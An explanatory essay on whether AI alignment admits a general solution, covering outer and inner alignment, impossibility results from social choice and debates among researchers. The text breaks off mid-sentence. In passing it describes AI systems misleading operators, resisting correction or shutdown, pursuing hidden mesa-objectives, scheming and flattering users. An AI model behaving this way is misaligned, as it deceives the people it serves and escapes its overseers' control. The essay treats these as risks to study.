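# Can there be a general solution to the AI alignment problem?

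## What would a general solution to alignment be?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI that reliably pursues the aims people intend. The term applies to today's chatbots and coding agents, but the field grew out of a worry about stronger systems. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to gather resources, mislead its operators and resist correction. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made this argument in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* and called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, prefers a narrower definition, in which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if it is honestly mistaken about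 what that is. A method could therefore solve alignment in Christiano's sense and still leave a system that does harm through incompetence.

Researchers usually split the problem in two. One part, called outer alignment, is stating the right goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that published Soares and Fallenstein's work, illustrates it with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in the talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the room floods. Mickey also wanted the floor to stay dry, but he didn't include that in the goal he gave the broom.

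Now suppose that Mickey states the goal perfectly and trains the broom by rewarding it whenever the cauldron is full and the floor is dry. During training, the cauldron is always beside the hearth. The broom may instead learn to fill whatever is beside the hearth, which earns the same reward until somebody moves the cauldron. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue the goal its makers stated.

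*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". A training process searches through possible programs for one that scores well on a "base objective". Sometimes the program it finds pursues a goal of its own, called a "mesa-objective". Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the programmers want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. A system like the broom, which looks aligned on its training data but would not be aligned in other situations, is "pseudo-aligned".

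Six years later Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, restated both halves for large language models. Outer alignment became the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment became the problem of making a model behave well for the right reasons, so that its good behaviour carries over to situations nobody can check. Hubinger thought most models of late 2025 were "pretty well aligned", partly because people could still read what the models did and catch the bad cases. In June 2026, Jack Clark was slightly less positive in *Import AI 461*. He called systems "somewhat aligned", with surprising failures in real use, and thought developers would need better techniques before letting AI build its own successors. Both writers worry that methods that work on present systems will stop working on later ones, which is why people want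 a general solution.

### Four things the phrase can mean

A general solution would not depend on how any particular AI system works inside. At least four kinds of solution fit that description, and some are much harder than others.

| Name | What it would be | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal test | One procedure that takes any AI system and correctly reports whether it is aligned | A proof that every such procedure gets at least one system wrong |
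| Universal converter | One procedure that takes any AI system and returns an aligned system of similar capability | A proof that every such procedure fails on at least one system |
| Recipe for a class | A way of building one kind of system, with good grounds for expecting the results to be aligned | Evidence that systems of that kind can still come out misaligned |
| Conditional theorem | A proof that every agent meeting listed conditions has a certain property | An error in the proof, or, for practical purposes, conditions that no real system meets |

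A universal test has to be sound, meaning it never approves a misaligned system, and complete, meaning it approves every aligned one. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, because a test that rejects everything is sound and a test that approves everything is complete.

The universal converter needs its clause about capability for a similar reason. Without it, a procedure that replaces every AI with a program that does nothing would arguably qualify, and nobody would use it. The clause makes the requirement very hard to meet, because it covers designs whose power comes from the same features that make them hard to control.

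A recipe for alignment can be more or less general. A method that works only for one company's next model is a system-specific solution. A method that works for any neural network that developers train by trial and error would be general enough for most practical purposes, even though it would be useless for a machine that works on a different principle.

A theorem about all agents that meet some condition can apply very broadly, but its conditions need close reading because it stays true even if no such agent ever exists. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an early formal problem of this kind, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964. A predictor receives one bit from its environment at each turn and must guess the next. The environment may be any process that a computer could run, so a theorem in this setting covers a vast range of worlds. But the setting places the predictor outside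 its environment, connected to it only by a stream of bits, whereas a real AI runs on hardware inside the world it predicts.

### Why the order of the words matters

A universal test for alignment would be a single method that classifies every AI system correctly. This is a stronger requirement than having, for each system, some method that classifies it correctly. If every system is either aligned or not aligned, two trivial methods are enough to meet the weaker requirement: one always answers "aligned" and the other always answers "not aligned". One of them is right about any given system, but this is useless because nobody knows which one.

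Logicians write "for every" as ∀ and "there is" as ∃. With *s* for a system and *M* for a method, the two claims are:

- ∀*s* ∃*M*: *M* is right about *s* (the stamps are enough);
- ∃*M* ∀*s*: *M* is right about *s* (one method has to serve for all).

If the stronger claim is false, then every method gets at least one system wrong (∀*M* ∃*s*: *M* is wrong about *s*). Different methods may fail on different systems, and the system a method gets wrong may be a contrived program that nobody would want to build. Undecidability results have this form, since they show that no single algorithm answers a particular question correctly for every input.

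A proof that no test works for every system does not rule out a reliable test for some systems. For example, an inspector who understands only traffic lights on fixed timers could read a light's timing table, approve the light if the table never shows green in both directions at once, and reject all other lights. This inspector would reject many safe lights of other designs but never approve a dangerous one, and a city that wants certified lights could buy the kind with timers. Similarly, the failure of a universal converter would show that some AI systems resist repair, but not that a developer who designs for alignment from the start must fail, since that developer needs only one good design. Conditional theorems would also remain valid, because they never covered systems outside their conditions.

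Aligning only one class of AI systems may not be enough. A fixed timer can control a road junction, but it is not obvious that any class of AI systems is both simple enough for developers to be confident it is aligned and capable enough to be useful. If the class that developers can align is less capable or more expensive than its rivals, other people may build the rivals. This is the main reason people want a general method for converting AI systems into aligned ones.

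### Where to draw the finishing line

Jan Leike (2022), in *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, gave one of the most demanding accounts. Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, described two ways to keep all future AI aligned. Either alignment research stays ahead of AI capabilities for ever, one generation after another, or somebody finds a once-and-for-all solution that "scales indefinitely". The second would need four parts:

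- a formal theory that defines, in mathematics, what it means for a system to be aligned with its principal, the person or group it serves;
- a fair process for finding out what people value;
- training techniques that produce fully aligned systems;
- tools for proving that a given system meets the definition.

Leike did not know whether such a solution was possible, and he acknowledged that the theory would have to handle tasks the principal cannot understand, people's inconsistent preferences, and the question of which parts of a complicated system make up "the agent". Just writing down the statement to be proved about a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) would take at least 175 gigabytes. The model would have something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, whereas the verification tools of 2022 could handle small image classifiers. The proof would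 also show only that the model was aligned with a description of human values, and that description would probably itself be a learned and faulty neural network.

This plan does not require a universal test. Leike's theory would make the statement "this system is fully aligned" either true or false for every system, but it would not provide a procedure for finding out which. A developer would need a proof only for the system they had trained, and could have trained it with the proof in mind. In the table's terms, the plan combines a very wide theory with a recipe.

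In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sets a much less demanding standard. He counts the problem as solved once four conditions hold. People have avoided a "loss of control", in which AI systems acting against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. They have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly every mental task. They have built superintelligent agents. And they can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities. In Carlsmith's terms, people have "avoided" the problem if they never build such agents, and "handled" it if they build them but can safely use them only for, say, mathematics.

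Carlsmith's definition deliberately leaves out several stricter standards: safety for the most powerful AI that could ever exist, safety that adds so little burden that careful developers can keep pace with reckless ones, safety that lasts permanently or even for the following few decades, and AI that fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection. Carlsmith argues that safe superintelligent AI would be the best help with whatever comes next, and that "it is not for us to solve the whole future". Carlsmith accepts the awkward consequence that one developer could solve alignment in this sense while another's rogue system was already loose.

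Suppose a company builds one superintelligent system and gets its best and safest work in every field, but doesn't know whether the next model will behave safely. The company has solved alignment by Carlsmith's definition, but by Leike's 2022 standard it has only stayed ahead of the problem for one more generation of models.

In the 2022 essay, Leike's immediate goal was already a system that does alignment research better than people do and could then help with the rest, rather than a once-and-for-all solution. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports large improvements over 2025 in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike writes that aligning a superintelligence is still unsolved, but maintains that researchers don't have to do it directly. In Leike's view, they need a model that is as good as they are at alignment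 research and that they trust to do it, and the model can take on the rest. Hubinger backs the same plan with more reservations, because aligning the automated researcher might already require solving some of the hard problems, and a race between developers might leave too little time for it to finish its work.

*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the idea that alignment can ever be finished. It compares alignment to bringing up children, staying married or running an economy, where people and circumstances keep changing. (The essay also doubts that anyone can settle whose values should count, which is a separate dispute.) A reader objected that a system able to manage and renegotiate such a relationship well would itself be the solution. The objection seems right as far as it goes. A thermostat never finishes regulating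 a room, but an engineer can still show that it keeps the temperature within limits under stated conditions. The essay does weaken the hope that developers could install a fixed set of values once and leave it alone.

### From general theory to existing machine learning

MIRI is the organisation best known for seeking a general theory of alignment. It dates its focus on agent foundations, the search for mathematical accounts of agency, goals and reasoning that hold for any agent, to 2013. In December 2014 it released Soares and Fallenstein's agenda with the post *Our new technical research agenda overview*. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to make an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers to correct their mistakes. Nobody then had a working design for smarter-than-human AI, so they chose problems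 that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face. Their model was Claude Shannon's 1950 account of perfect chess as a search through a tree of moves. No computer could complete that search, but programmers could use the account to understand what their shortcuts were approximating. MIRI turned to more engineering-heavy work between 2017 and 2020, began to scale back alignment research from late 2020, and moved towards public awareness and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). Abram Demski, a member of the agent foundations team, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the team closed that year. MIRI presented the new strategy as the most promising way to serve its mission, which does not show that a general theory is impossible.

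In 2016, Christiano argued that researchers should not wait to work out how to align "prosaic" AI, meaning human-level AI built with roughly the existing machine learning methods and more computing power, but no new insight into how intelligence works. Christiano thought there was a better than one-in-ten chance that developers would reach human-level AI this way. Some at MIRI thought that aligning it was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. In online discussion, Christiano at first described the goal as transforming an arbitrary AI into an aligned one, which would require a universal converter. After a critic answered that no such converter could exist, Christiano restated the aim as finding a separate recipe for each research programme that might produce powerful AI. Each recipe would use the programme's own type of model, training algorithm and hardware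 to produce an aligned system able to compete with the unaligned one, at an extra cost that grows more slowly than the cost of the programme itself. Christiano expected some programmes to have no such recipe, and thought that clearly demonstrating this would also be valuable, because it would give developers a reason to handle those programmes with care.

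## Is there a well-defined target to align AI with?

Each of Christiano's recipes is supposed to produce an aligned system, which assumes that "aligned" has a definite meaning. If it doesn't, there is no definite problem for a general solution to solve. Gerrit Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) that alignment is not well defined, that nobody can guarantee it in general even after defining it, and that it would not make society safe anyway, partly because aligned systems can still behave badly as a group.

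### Can a bad outcome show that a system was misaligned?

Großmann points out that people use "misaligned" in two senses. Some mean that a system departed from what its users or developers intended, whether or not it caused harm. Others mean that its behaviour harmed people or society.

Harm is an unreliable sign of misalignment because intentions are easy to reconstruct afterwards. A user's intention could be the literal instruction, the broader goal behind it, the result the user expected, or any result the user would have been happy with. Someone who chooses among these only after seeing the result can call almost any harm "unintended" and blame misalignment for it, so no evidence could count against the claim that the system was misaligned.

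Großmann's example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2000, 17 years before human researchers published it. Suppose a laboratory had asked the system for a better way to translate text. As far as the laboratory could tell in 2000, the system did what its developers wanted, and did it very well. Now suppose that Transformers contribute to severe social harm decades later. Anyone who defines alignment by its consequences has to conclude that the system was misaligned in 2000, although neither the system nor the request has changed. If Transformers later helped to cure several diseases, that conclusion might change again, and the definition doesn't specify when to stop counting consequences.

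Courts face the same problem in negligence cases and judge people by what they could have known when they acted. Großmann wants to judge AI systems the same way, against a target fixed in advance. This seems right, but it is an argument against one definition of alignment, not all of them. It doesn't affect Christiano's definition, which depends on what the AI is trying to do.

If the system in 2000 had foreseen the harm and kept quiet about it, most people would call it misaligned, regardless of what the laboratory knew. To judge the system fairly, we would therefore need to find out what both it and its developers knew.

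Bad outcomes can help people find misalignment even if they don't define it. OpenAI uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood gets worse and then check whether ChatGPT did something misaligned that might explain the change. The company uses mood to choose which conversations to examine more closely, not as a goal for the model.

### Whose values, and from what date?

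Setting a target in advance means choosing one, and people disagree about what to choose. Großmann shows that even small technical jobs can require such a choice. Language programs often represent each word as a list of numbers, and these lists pick up associations from the training text. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Both associations were in the data, so the researchers had to judge that the first was a harmful stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning.

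The essay that compared alignment to marriage and bringing up children, *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, makes the same complaint on a larger scale. Its author, Nate Sharpe, goes through the people and principles that an AI might answer to, and finds something wrong with each:

- Individual users may want harmful things, or may simply enjoy flattery. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model after positive feedback from users had helped to make it sycophantic.
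- Shareholders want profit, which developers would pursue through measures such as how long people stay on a site.
- Majorities sometimes oppress minorities.
- AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group.
- Nobody knows how to specify objective morality, or what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Asking a very capable AI to work it out would be safe only if that AI were already aligned.

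One reader replied that most societies already have a fairly consistent answer. Capable adults make their own decisions unless they significantly harm somebody else, and they are mostly free not to help others. AI companies' usage policies follow roughly the same rule: people may use AI to help themselves but not to hurt others. This rule covers many everyday requests, but it does not specify what counts as harm. The reader also conceded exceptions, such as taxes that make people help each other.

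Another reader replied that the alignment problem doesn't usually include the question of whom to align an AI with. On this view, alignment is the technical job of getting an AI to pursue a target that somebody else chooses. That makes the job much better defined, but whoever chooses the target still faces the harder question of what it should be.

Großmann adds that people may not know enough to judge an action even when they agree about values. Suppose a drug company asks an AI to improve the way a medicine binds to a protein. As far as anyone knows, the request is harmless. Then a new disease emerges that depends on a very similar interaction, and the same help could now be useful to someone making a weapon. But by the standard Großmann takes from negligence law, the AI did nothing wrong when it helped. The example is a problem mainly for people who judge alignment by consequences.

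A more serious difficulty is that values change. Many views about gender, sexuality and speech that were common a few decades ago are now much less acceptable. AI may itself cause some of this change, an effect Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, people who deal with AI every day might become more willing to let it act on its own. A system that took more initiative than people wanted in 2026 could then be doing exactly what they want in 2030, because using it had changed their minds.

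A little notation helps to show what is wrong here. Write *v*₁ for what people value now, *v*₂ for what they will value in five years, and *b* for how the AI behaves in between. If AI affects people's values, then *v*₂ depends on *b*:

*v*₂ = *g*(*v*₁, *b*)

Someone who wants AI to be "aligned with people's values" could judge its behavior by the values people hold before it acts or by the values they hold afterward. If developers train an AI to do well by the later values, it can succeed by changing what people want as well as by doing what they already want. Judging by the earlier values removes the incentive to change people, but it also holds the AI to values that people may have good reasons to abandon. Developers could update the target every year, but the AI may already have influenced the people who approve each update, since they would have spent the year using it.

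Either choice gives a definite target, so performative target shift does not show that alignment is meaningless. But it does show that an honest developer could set a target, meet it, and still help push society into a state that people in *v*₁ would have hated. Newspapers and schools also shape the values by which people later judge them, but a single AI system may talk to far more people.

### Why voting does not settle it

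If people disagree about the target, they could vote on it. Suppose that three people rank three possible answers from a chatbot:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are comparing three answers, A, B and C. Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Whichever answer wins, two of the three people prefer the same other answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, and notes that it can arise even though each person's preferences are consistent.

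The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that more complicated voting rules run into similar trouble. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. Suppose that there are at least three options and that people may rank them in any order. No rule for combining their rankings into one group ranking can then meet all of these conditions:

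- if everybody prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B;
- the group's order for A and B depends only on how people rank those two;
- the group ranking contains no cycles;
- no single person always gets their way.

Mishra also uses a theorem by Amartya Sen, which shows that no method of group choice can both let at least two people each decide some private matter of their own and avoid ever picking an option when everyone prefers another. Mishra concludes that human feedback cannot produce an AI that respects every user's private preferences, and that developers should align models with particular groups instead.

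Developers can avoid the problems these theorems describe in several ways. A chatbot doesn't have to give everybody the same answer, so developers can let each user decide private matters in their own conversations. This overrides a unanimous preference only in the unusual cases where people care what other people's chatbots tell them. Developers can also stop requiring a single winning answer. Halpern and colleagues describe "maximal lotteries", which choose an answer at random, with the odds set so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat the lottery in a majority vote on average. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the lottery gives each answer a one-in-three chance.

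Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only people's rankings. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that some of Arrow's assumptions, such as that one person's preferences can't be compared with another's, may not apply to AI. Eckersley finds another group of theorems more worrying because they don't depend on disagreement between people. They show that principles a single person might hold can conflict.

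The simplest of these, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, is about which of two possible populations is better, when everything else about them is equal. It has four conditions:

- **Quality.** There is at least one population of equally and very well-off people that is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Inequality aversion.** For any group of well-off people, there is a larger group of badly-off people such that giving everybody in both groups the same welfare would be at least as good as leaving them unequal. This holds even if the shared level is only a little above what the badly-off group had.
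- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everybody in one is equally well off and better off than anybody in the other, that population is better.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everybody better off and adding new people with lives worth living does not make things worse.

In a made-up example, a very good life has a welfare of 100, and a life barely worth living has a welfare of 1, 2 or 3. The population in the quality condition is 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 100.

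1. Raise those 1,000 people to 101 and add a million people at 1. By dominance addition, this is no worse than the original population.
2. Put everybody at 2 instead. By inequality aversion, this is at least as good as the unequal population, provided that a million extra people is enough. (If it isn't, add more.)
3. Raise everybody from 2 to 3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better.

So a population of 1,001,000 people with lives barely worth living is better than one of 1,000 people with wonderful lives. But by the quality condition, the smaller population is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living. Therefore, no complete and consistent ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

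Eckersley argues that letting the AI learn its values from people doesn't avoid this if it still learns a complete ranking. He proposes letting the AI treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank. It must leave at least two comparisons in the circle open, because if it left only one open, the others would imply an answer to it. The AI would then need something to do when it has no ranking, such as waiting or asking a person, and Eckersley admits that none of the options is ideal.

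Arrhenius's theorem rules out one kind of target, a complete ranking of populations that respects all four principles. This matters for an AI that runs the world, and Eckersley thinks it already matters for software that allocates medical care or chooses military targets. A developer can still build an AI that follows a more modest set of rules. Großmann mentions a similar reply by Dai and Xiao, who argue that developers can manage conflicting objectives together without resolving the conflict. Großmann agrees that this approach can produce useful systems, but points out that somebody will have to keep making moral choices.

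### More modest targets

Discussions of alignment often use "what the user wants" and "human values" interchangeably. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets and gives an objection to each.

| Target | What the AI does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may take me too literally, as happened to King Midas when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold |
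| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed, or mean to hurt somebody |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | I may be addicted, or have learned to expect very little from life |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational and informed person can still want to harm others |
| Interests | What is objectively good for me | Stealing might be good for me |
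| Values | What it morally ought to do | People disagree about morality |

Much of the argument about vagueness is about the bottom row. It is far easier to say whether an AI followed an instruction than whether it did what it morally ought to do. But instructions give the least protection against a foolish or malicious user, so Gabriel prefers moral principles that combine several of the targets, such as letting people direct an AI as they like unless doing so would harm somebody else.

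On this view, people can align AI without first discovering the true morality, as long as they have a fair way to choose principles that people with different beliefs can accept. They might look for principles that many cultures already support for their own reasons, such as human rights. They might ask what principles people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they were or what they believed. Or they might deliberate and vote on which principles to use.

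Gabriel sees problems with all of these. Rights against violence, for example, have wide support but wouldn't guide an AI in most situations. Rights to food and health care would give it more guidance but have less support. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 ethics codes for AI in 2019 and found that the codes were converging on principles such as fairness and privacy but differed on what those principles meant.

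In *A matter of principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) defined the right target for an AI as whatever principles a fair process produces. They argued that other popular targets, such as following people's intentions or being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when an AI deals with many people in many fields. The abstract of a talk on this proposal at the University of Oxford adds that those targets neglect the need to justify an AI's behaviour to the people it affects.

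Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but replies that people would still have to define a fair process. That is true, but defining a process may be easier than agreeing on values. People who disagree deeply about abortion or euthanasia often accept the same courts and elections, even though Arrow's theorem applies to elections too.

The methods developers use today fall well short of a fair process. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Schuster and Kilov argued that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions for AI each fail to give an AI's answers enough legitimacy on moral questions about which reasonable people disagree.

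Even a perfectly fair process for choosing principles would leave some interpretation to the AI. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle particular cases. When people use a set of principles to label training examples, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer in a substantial share of cases. Somebody has to interpret them, and the AI does much of this once it is in use. Legal systems have the same problem and use judges and appeals to handle it.

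### Filling in the blanks

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) treats alignment as a relation between what people are aligning and what they are aligning it to. It finds that researchers differ on both. Some want models to carry out tasks reliably, some want the AI in use today not to make social problems worse, and some want to prevent a future AI from taking over. These aims can conflict. For example, training a model to make fewer factual errors might reduce misinformation, but it might also make a scheming model better at scheming.

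To decide whether a particular system is aligned, people need a few more details. A fuller version of the relation has five blanks: system *S*, which serves principal *P*, is aligned with target *T* under deployment conditions *D*, with tolerance for failure *ε*. When somebody can count the failures, this becomes

Pr(*S* violates *T*, given *D*) ≤ *ε*

The principal does not appear in the formula because the principal's role is to choose *T* and revise it.

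Take an assistant that books appointments for a dental practice.

- **System:** a particular version of a language model, with its instructions and its access to the practice's calendar and text messages.
- **Principal:** the practice manager.
- **Target:** a page of rules. The assistant must not book two patients into one slot, move an appointment without the patient's agreement, or tell anybody about another person's appointment, and it must pass medical questions to a nurse.
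- **Deployment conditions:** text messages in English from patients, with the present calendar software.
- **Tolerance:** at most one broken rule in 10,000 messages. If the practice gets 200 messages a day, this allows about one mistake every 50 days.

Suppose the assistant gives Friday's last slot to a patient who wants a routine cleaning, and another patient's infection gets much worse over the weekend. The manager can check the messages to see whether the assistant broke a rule. If it didn't, the manager may want better rules, but the assistant was not misaligned with the rules it had. This answers Großmann's objection about judging by outcomes.

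The voting theorems aren't a problem here either. The manager alone sets the rules, which makes the manager a dictator in Arrow's sense, but the rules cover only a calendar. The manager can write new ones if their views change.

Some of the other objections remain. The privacy rule forbids telling a father about his 17-year-old daughter's appointment, but the manager may never have thought about parents. Patients who dislike the assistant asking them to move their appointments may get used to it and stop complaining. The rules may also be unfair to patients who don't send text messages, and an assistant can be perfectly aligned with unfair rules.

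For a general-purpose chatbot, the blanks are much harder to fill. OpenAI has a written target for its models, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. But the people affected by ChatGPT disagree about far more than a dentist's patients do, and they can ask it about almost anything. A small tolerance also allows more failures at this scale. With ten million conversations a day, one failure per million would be ten failures a day.

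Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, so the dental assistant isn't a counterexample to the paper. But the example shows where the disagreement lies. "Aligned" has a clear meaning when somebody fills in all five blanks, and that meaning becomes less clear as the principal grows from one manager to all of humanity and the target grows from a page of rules to everything people care about.

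### Which general results need an account of human values?

A general method could work for any target someone supplies. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis", in which researchers solve the technical problem first and people add their values later.

Gabriel doubts that the two jobs are so separate. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its total score. This suits moral theories such as utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total happiness, better than theories on which people have rights that no amount of happiness can outweigh. Gabriel also thought in 2020 that theories based on giving reasons would need abilities well beyond those of most AI at the time. That concern has weakened now that developers train language models with written principles.

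A more recent theorem gives a mathematical reason for doubt. In training from human feedback, developers usually fit a reward model, a formula that scores every possible answer. The theorem, by Ge and colleagues and presented by Halpern and colleagues, covers reward models that add up an answer's features, giving each feature a fixed weight. For a broad family of fitting methods, including the standard one, the reward model can score one answer above another that everyone prefers. This happens because the same weights have to fit every comparison at once, and the best overall fit can get a unanimous comparison wrong. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to more flexible reward models.

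So a method that takes the target as an input must be qualified as working only for certain kinds of targets. This condition is still far weaker than requiring a complete account of human values. One can test whether a general result needs such an account by replacing "human values" in its statement with a plain rule, such as "keep the floor dry", and seeing whether anything worth knowing remains.

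A method for inner alignment passes this test easily. If researchers could make any neural network pursue the goal they trained it for, they would have solved a major part of the problem, whether that goal was keeping a floor dry or promoting justice. A proof that no procedure can check every AI system would also pass if it held even for simple, precise rules.

A method for building AI that accepts shutdown also has to specify who may shut the AI down and what counts as resisting. People can probably agree on much of this without agreeing about morality, since, as Jha and colleagues observe, almost nobody wants an AI takeover. But an AI could also avoid shutdown by talking its operators out of it, and people disagree about where honest persuasion ends and manipulation begins, so a small part of the disagreement about values remains.

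The once-and-for-all solution that Leike described in 2022 fails the test because it includes finding out what people value and proving that a system is aligned with it. What Gabriel calls "maximalist" alignment, aligning AI with the best scheme of values for a whole society or the whole world, also fails. Großmann's objections are strongest against these plans. They show mainly that a method that takes its target as an input would be incomplete, since it would work just as well for a government that wanted obedient censors as for a dentist who wanted help with scheduling.

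## Does alignment research need a particular system and task in view?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that people who work on alignment methods before choosing a target tend to avoid the hardest question, which is what the AI is for. In 2022 he discussed alignment proposals with some junior researchers, and a listener published a paraphrase that merges them into one character called Bob. (Yudkowsky approved the publication but warned that the paraphrase missed a lot.)

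Bob assumes a perfect solution to outer alignment and starts to explain how he would get inner alignment, by building a human-level AI that only answers questions and having it design an agent. Yudkowsky interrupts to ask what Bob wants the system to do. Bob wants it to avoid developing a goal of its own and, when asked again, says that it should not kill anyone and should share human values. Yudkowsky asks what it would do to keep people alive, and whether that involves computer chips or politics. Bob suggests letting the system work that out. Yudkowsky replies that Bob now plans to give a superintelligent system complete freedom and hope for the best. He compares Bob to a start-up founder who is excited about the company's database but can't name a customer.

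Vague proposals are hard to criticise because the proposer can give a reasonable-sounding answer to each objection by imagining a different system, even if no single system fits all the answers. Suppose somebody proposes a safe AI for medical research. If a critic objects that it would be too weak to matter, the proposer can imagine it designing cures unaided. If the critic then objects that such an AI could also design a plague, the proposer can imagine a better search engine instead.

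A reader who knew Yudkowsky's views listed other mistakes that a concrete task would expose. The plan might take longer than developers will have. It might need an AI that reasons in detail about human minds, a dangerous ability that the task doesn't require. Or the proposer might not have decided between a limited AI that people can correct and one that acts on humanity's deepest values.

Yudkowsky has a particular kind of task in mind. He expects that a single AI could become enormously powerful very quickly, so the first people to align one would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Christiano disagrees, and wants aligned AI to speed up useful work, including alignment research, as fast as AI speeds up dangerous technology. This answers Yudkowsky's question without naming one task, because Christiano expects many AI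 systems to do most kinds of work. How specific the answer has to be depends partly on whose forecast is right.

### Tools and plans

One commenter replied to Yudkowsky with an example from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. A website can apply one to every password and store only the results, so a thief who copies them doesn't get the passwords directly. When somebody logs in, the site applies the function to the password they enter and compares the result with the stored one.

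In the commenter's version of the conversation, Alice explains that one-way functions would make passwords safer, and Bob keeps asking whether people will do good or bad things once they can prove who they are. Alice doesn't know, but she reasonably thinks the world will be better if people can prove their identity. The commenter thought many alignment tools are similar. Almost everybody wants to stay alive, so better ways to specify what an AI should do would probably help whoever used them.

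Another reader answered that "I hope people will use it for good" is fine for authentication but not for alignment, because doing good is the point of alignment. This objection is fair for a complete alignment plan, but not for every part of one. For example, a reliable way to find out what goal an AI is pursuing would help anyone trying to build a beneficial AI.

The example also shows that a tool needs a precise definition if it is to be useful before anyone knows its uses. Cryptographers can define a one-way function precisely without mentioning passwords, and can check a candidate against the definition. Many of the tools alignment researchers would like to build have no such definition yet. For example, they might want a method that stops an AI from developing its own goals, but people disagree about what counts as a goal.

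A third reader described how password security developed. People who shared a computer used passwords to keep their files private. Then administrators started reading the password file, so engineers stored the outputs of one-way functions instead of the passwords themselves. When attackers compiled long tables of common passwords and their outputs, websites demanded more complicated passwords, and later a second proof of identity. Each time, engineers adopted ideas that academics had already worked out, but only when a particular attack made them necessary.

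A researcher can do useful work without a particular system in mind, but somebody still has to connect that work to a particular system. Another participant suggested that people trying to understand intelligence should keep several possible uses in mind, while people proposing to build something need one use in mind.

### The case for theory about any agent

Yudkowsky himself has defended research with no particular machine in view. His dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) is set in a world where people build rockets but don't know Newton's laws. Many of them assume a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing the rocket at it. A mathematician instead studies how fast a cannon would have to fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. She doesn't want to send anybody to the Moon by cannon, but people who can't solve the cannonball problem don't understand gravity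 well enough to plan a real flight. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, uses the same comparison to explain MIRI's research. A Moon mission needs a rocket that can leave the Earth and a place to land, but also the technical work of getting the rocket there.

Some readers found this hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's treatment of Bob. One of them replied that MIRI was trying to become less confused about intelligence, while Bob was proposing to build something, and an engineer who proposes a flight to the Moon should be able to say where it will land.

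John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gave a different argument for general theory in 2022. A system that optimises hard for a proxy will find cases where the proxy and the real goal differ. Wentworth therefore wants definitions that hold under any amount of optimisation, and takes information theory as a model. Suppose a computer leaks a faint radio signal, and an engineer wants to stop spies from learning anything from it. Reducing the correlation between the leaked signal and the signals inside the machine to zero isn't enough. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is its square, the correlation is zero, but a spy who picks up a 0 knows that the internal signal was 0.

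The right measure is mutual information. It is zero only when

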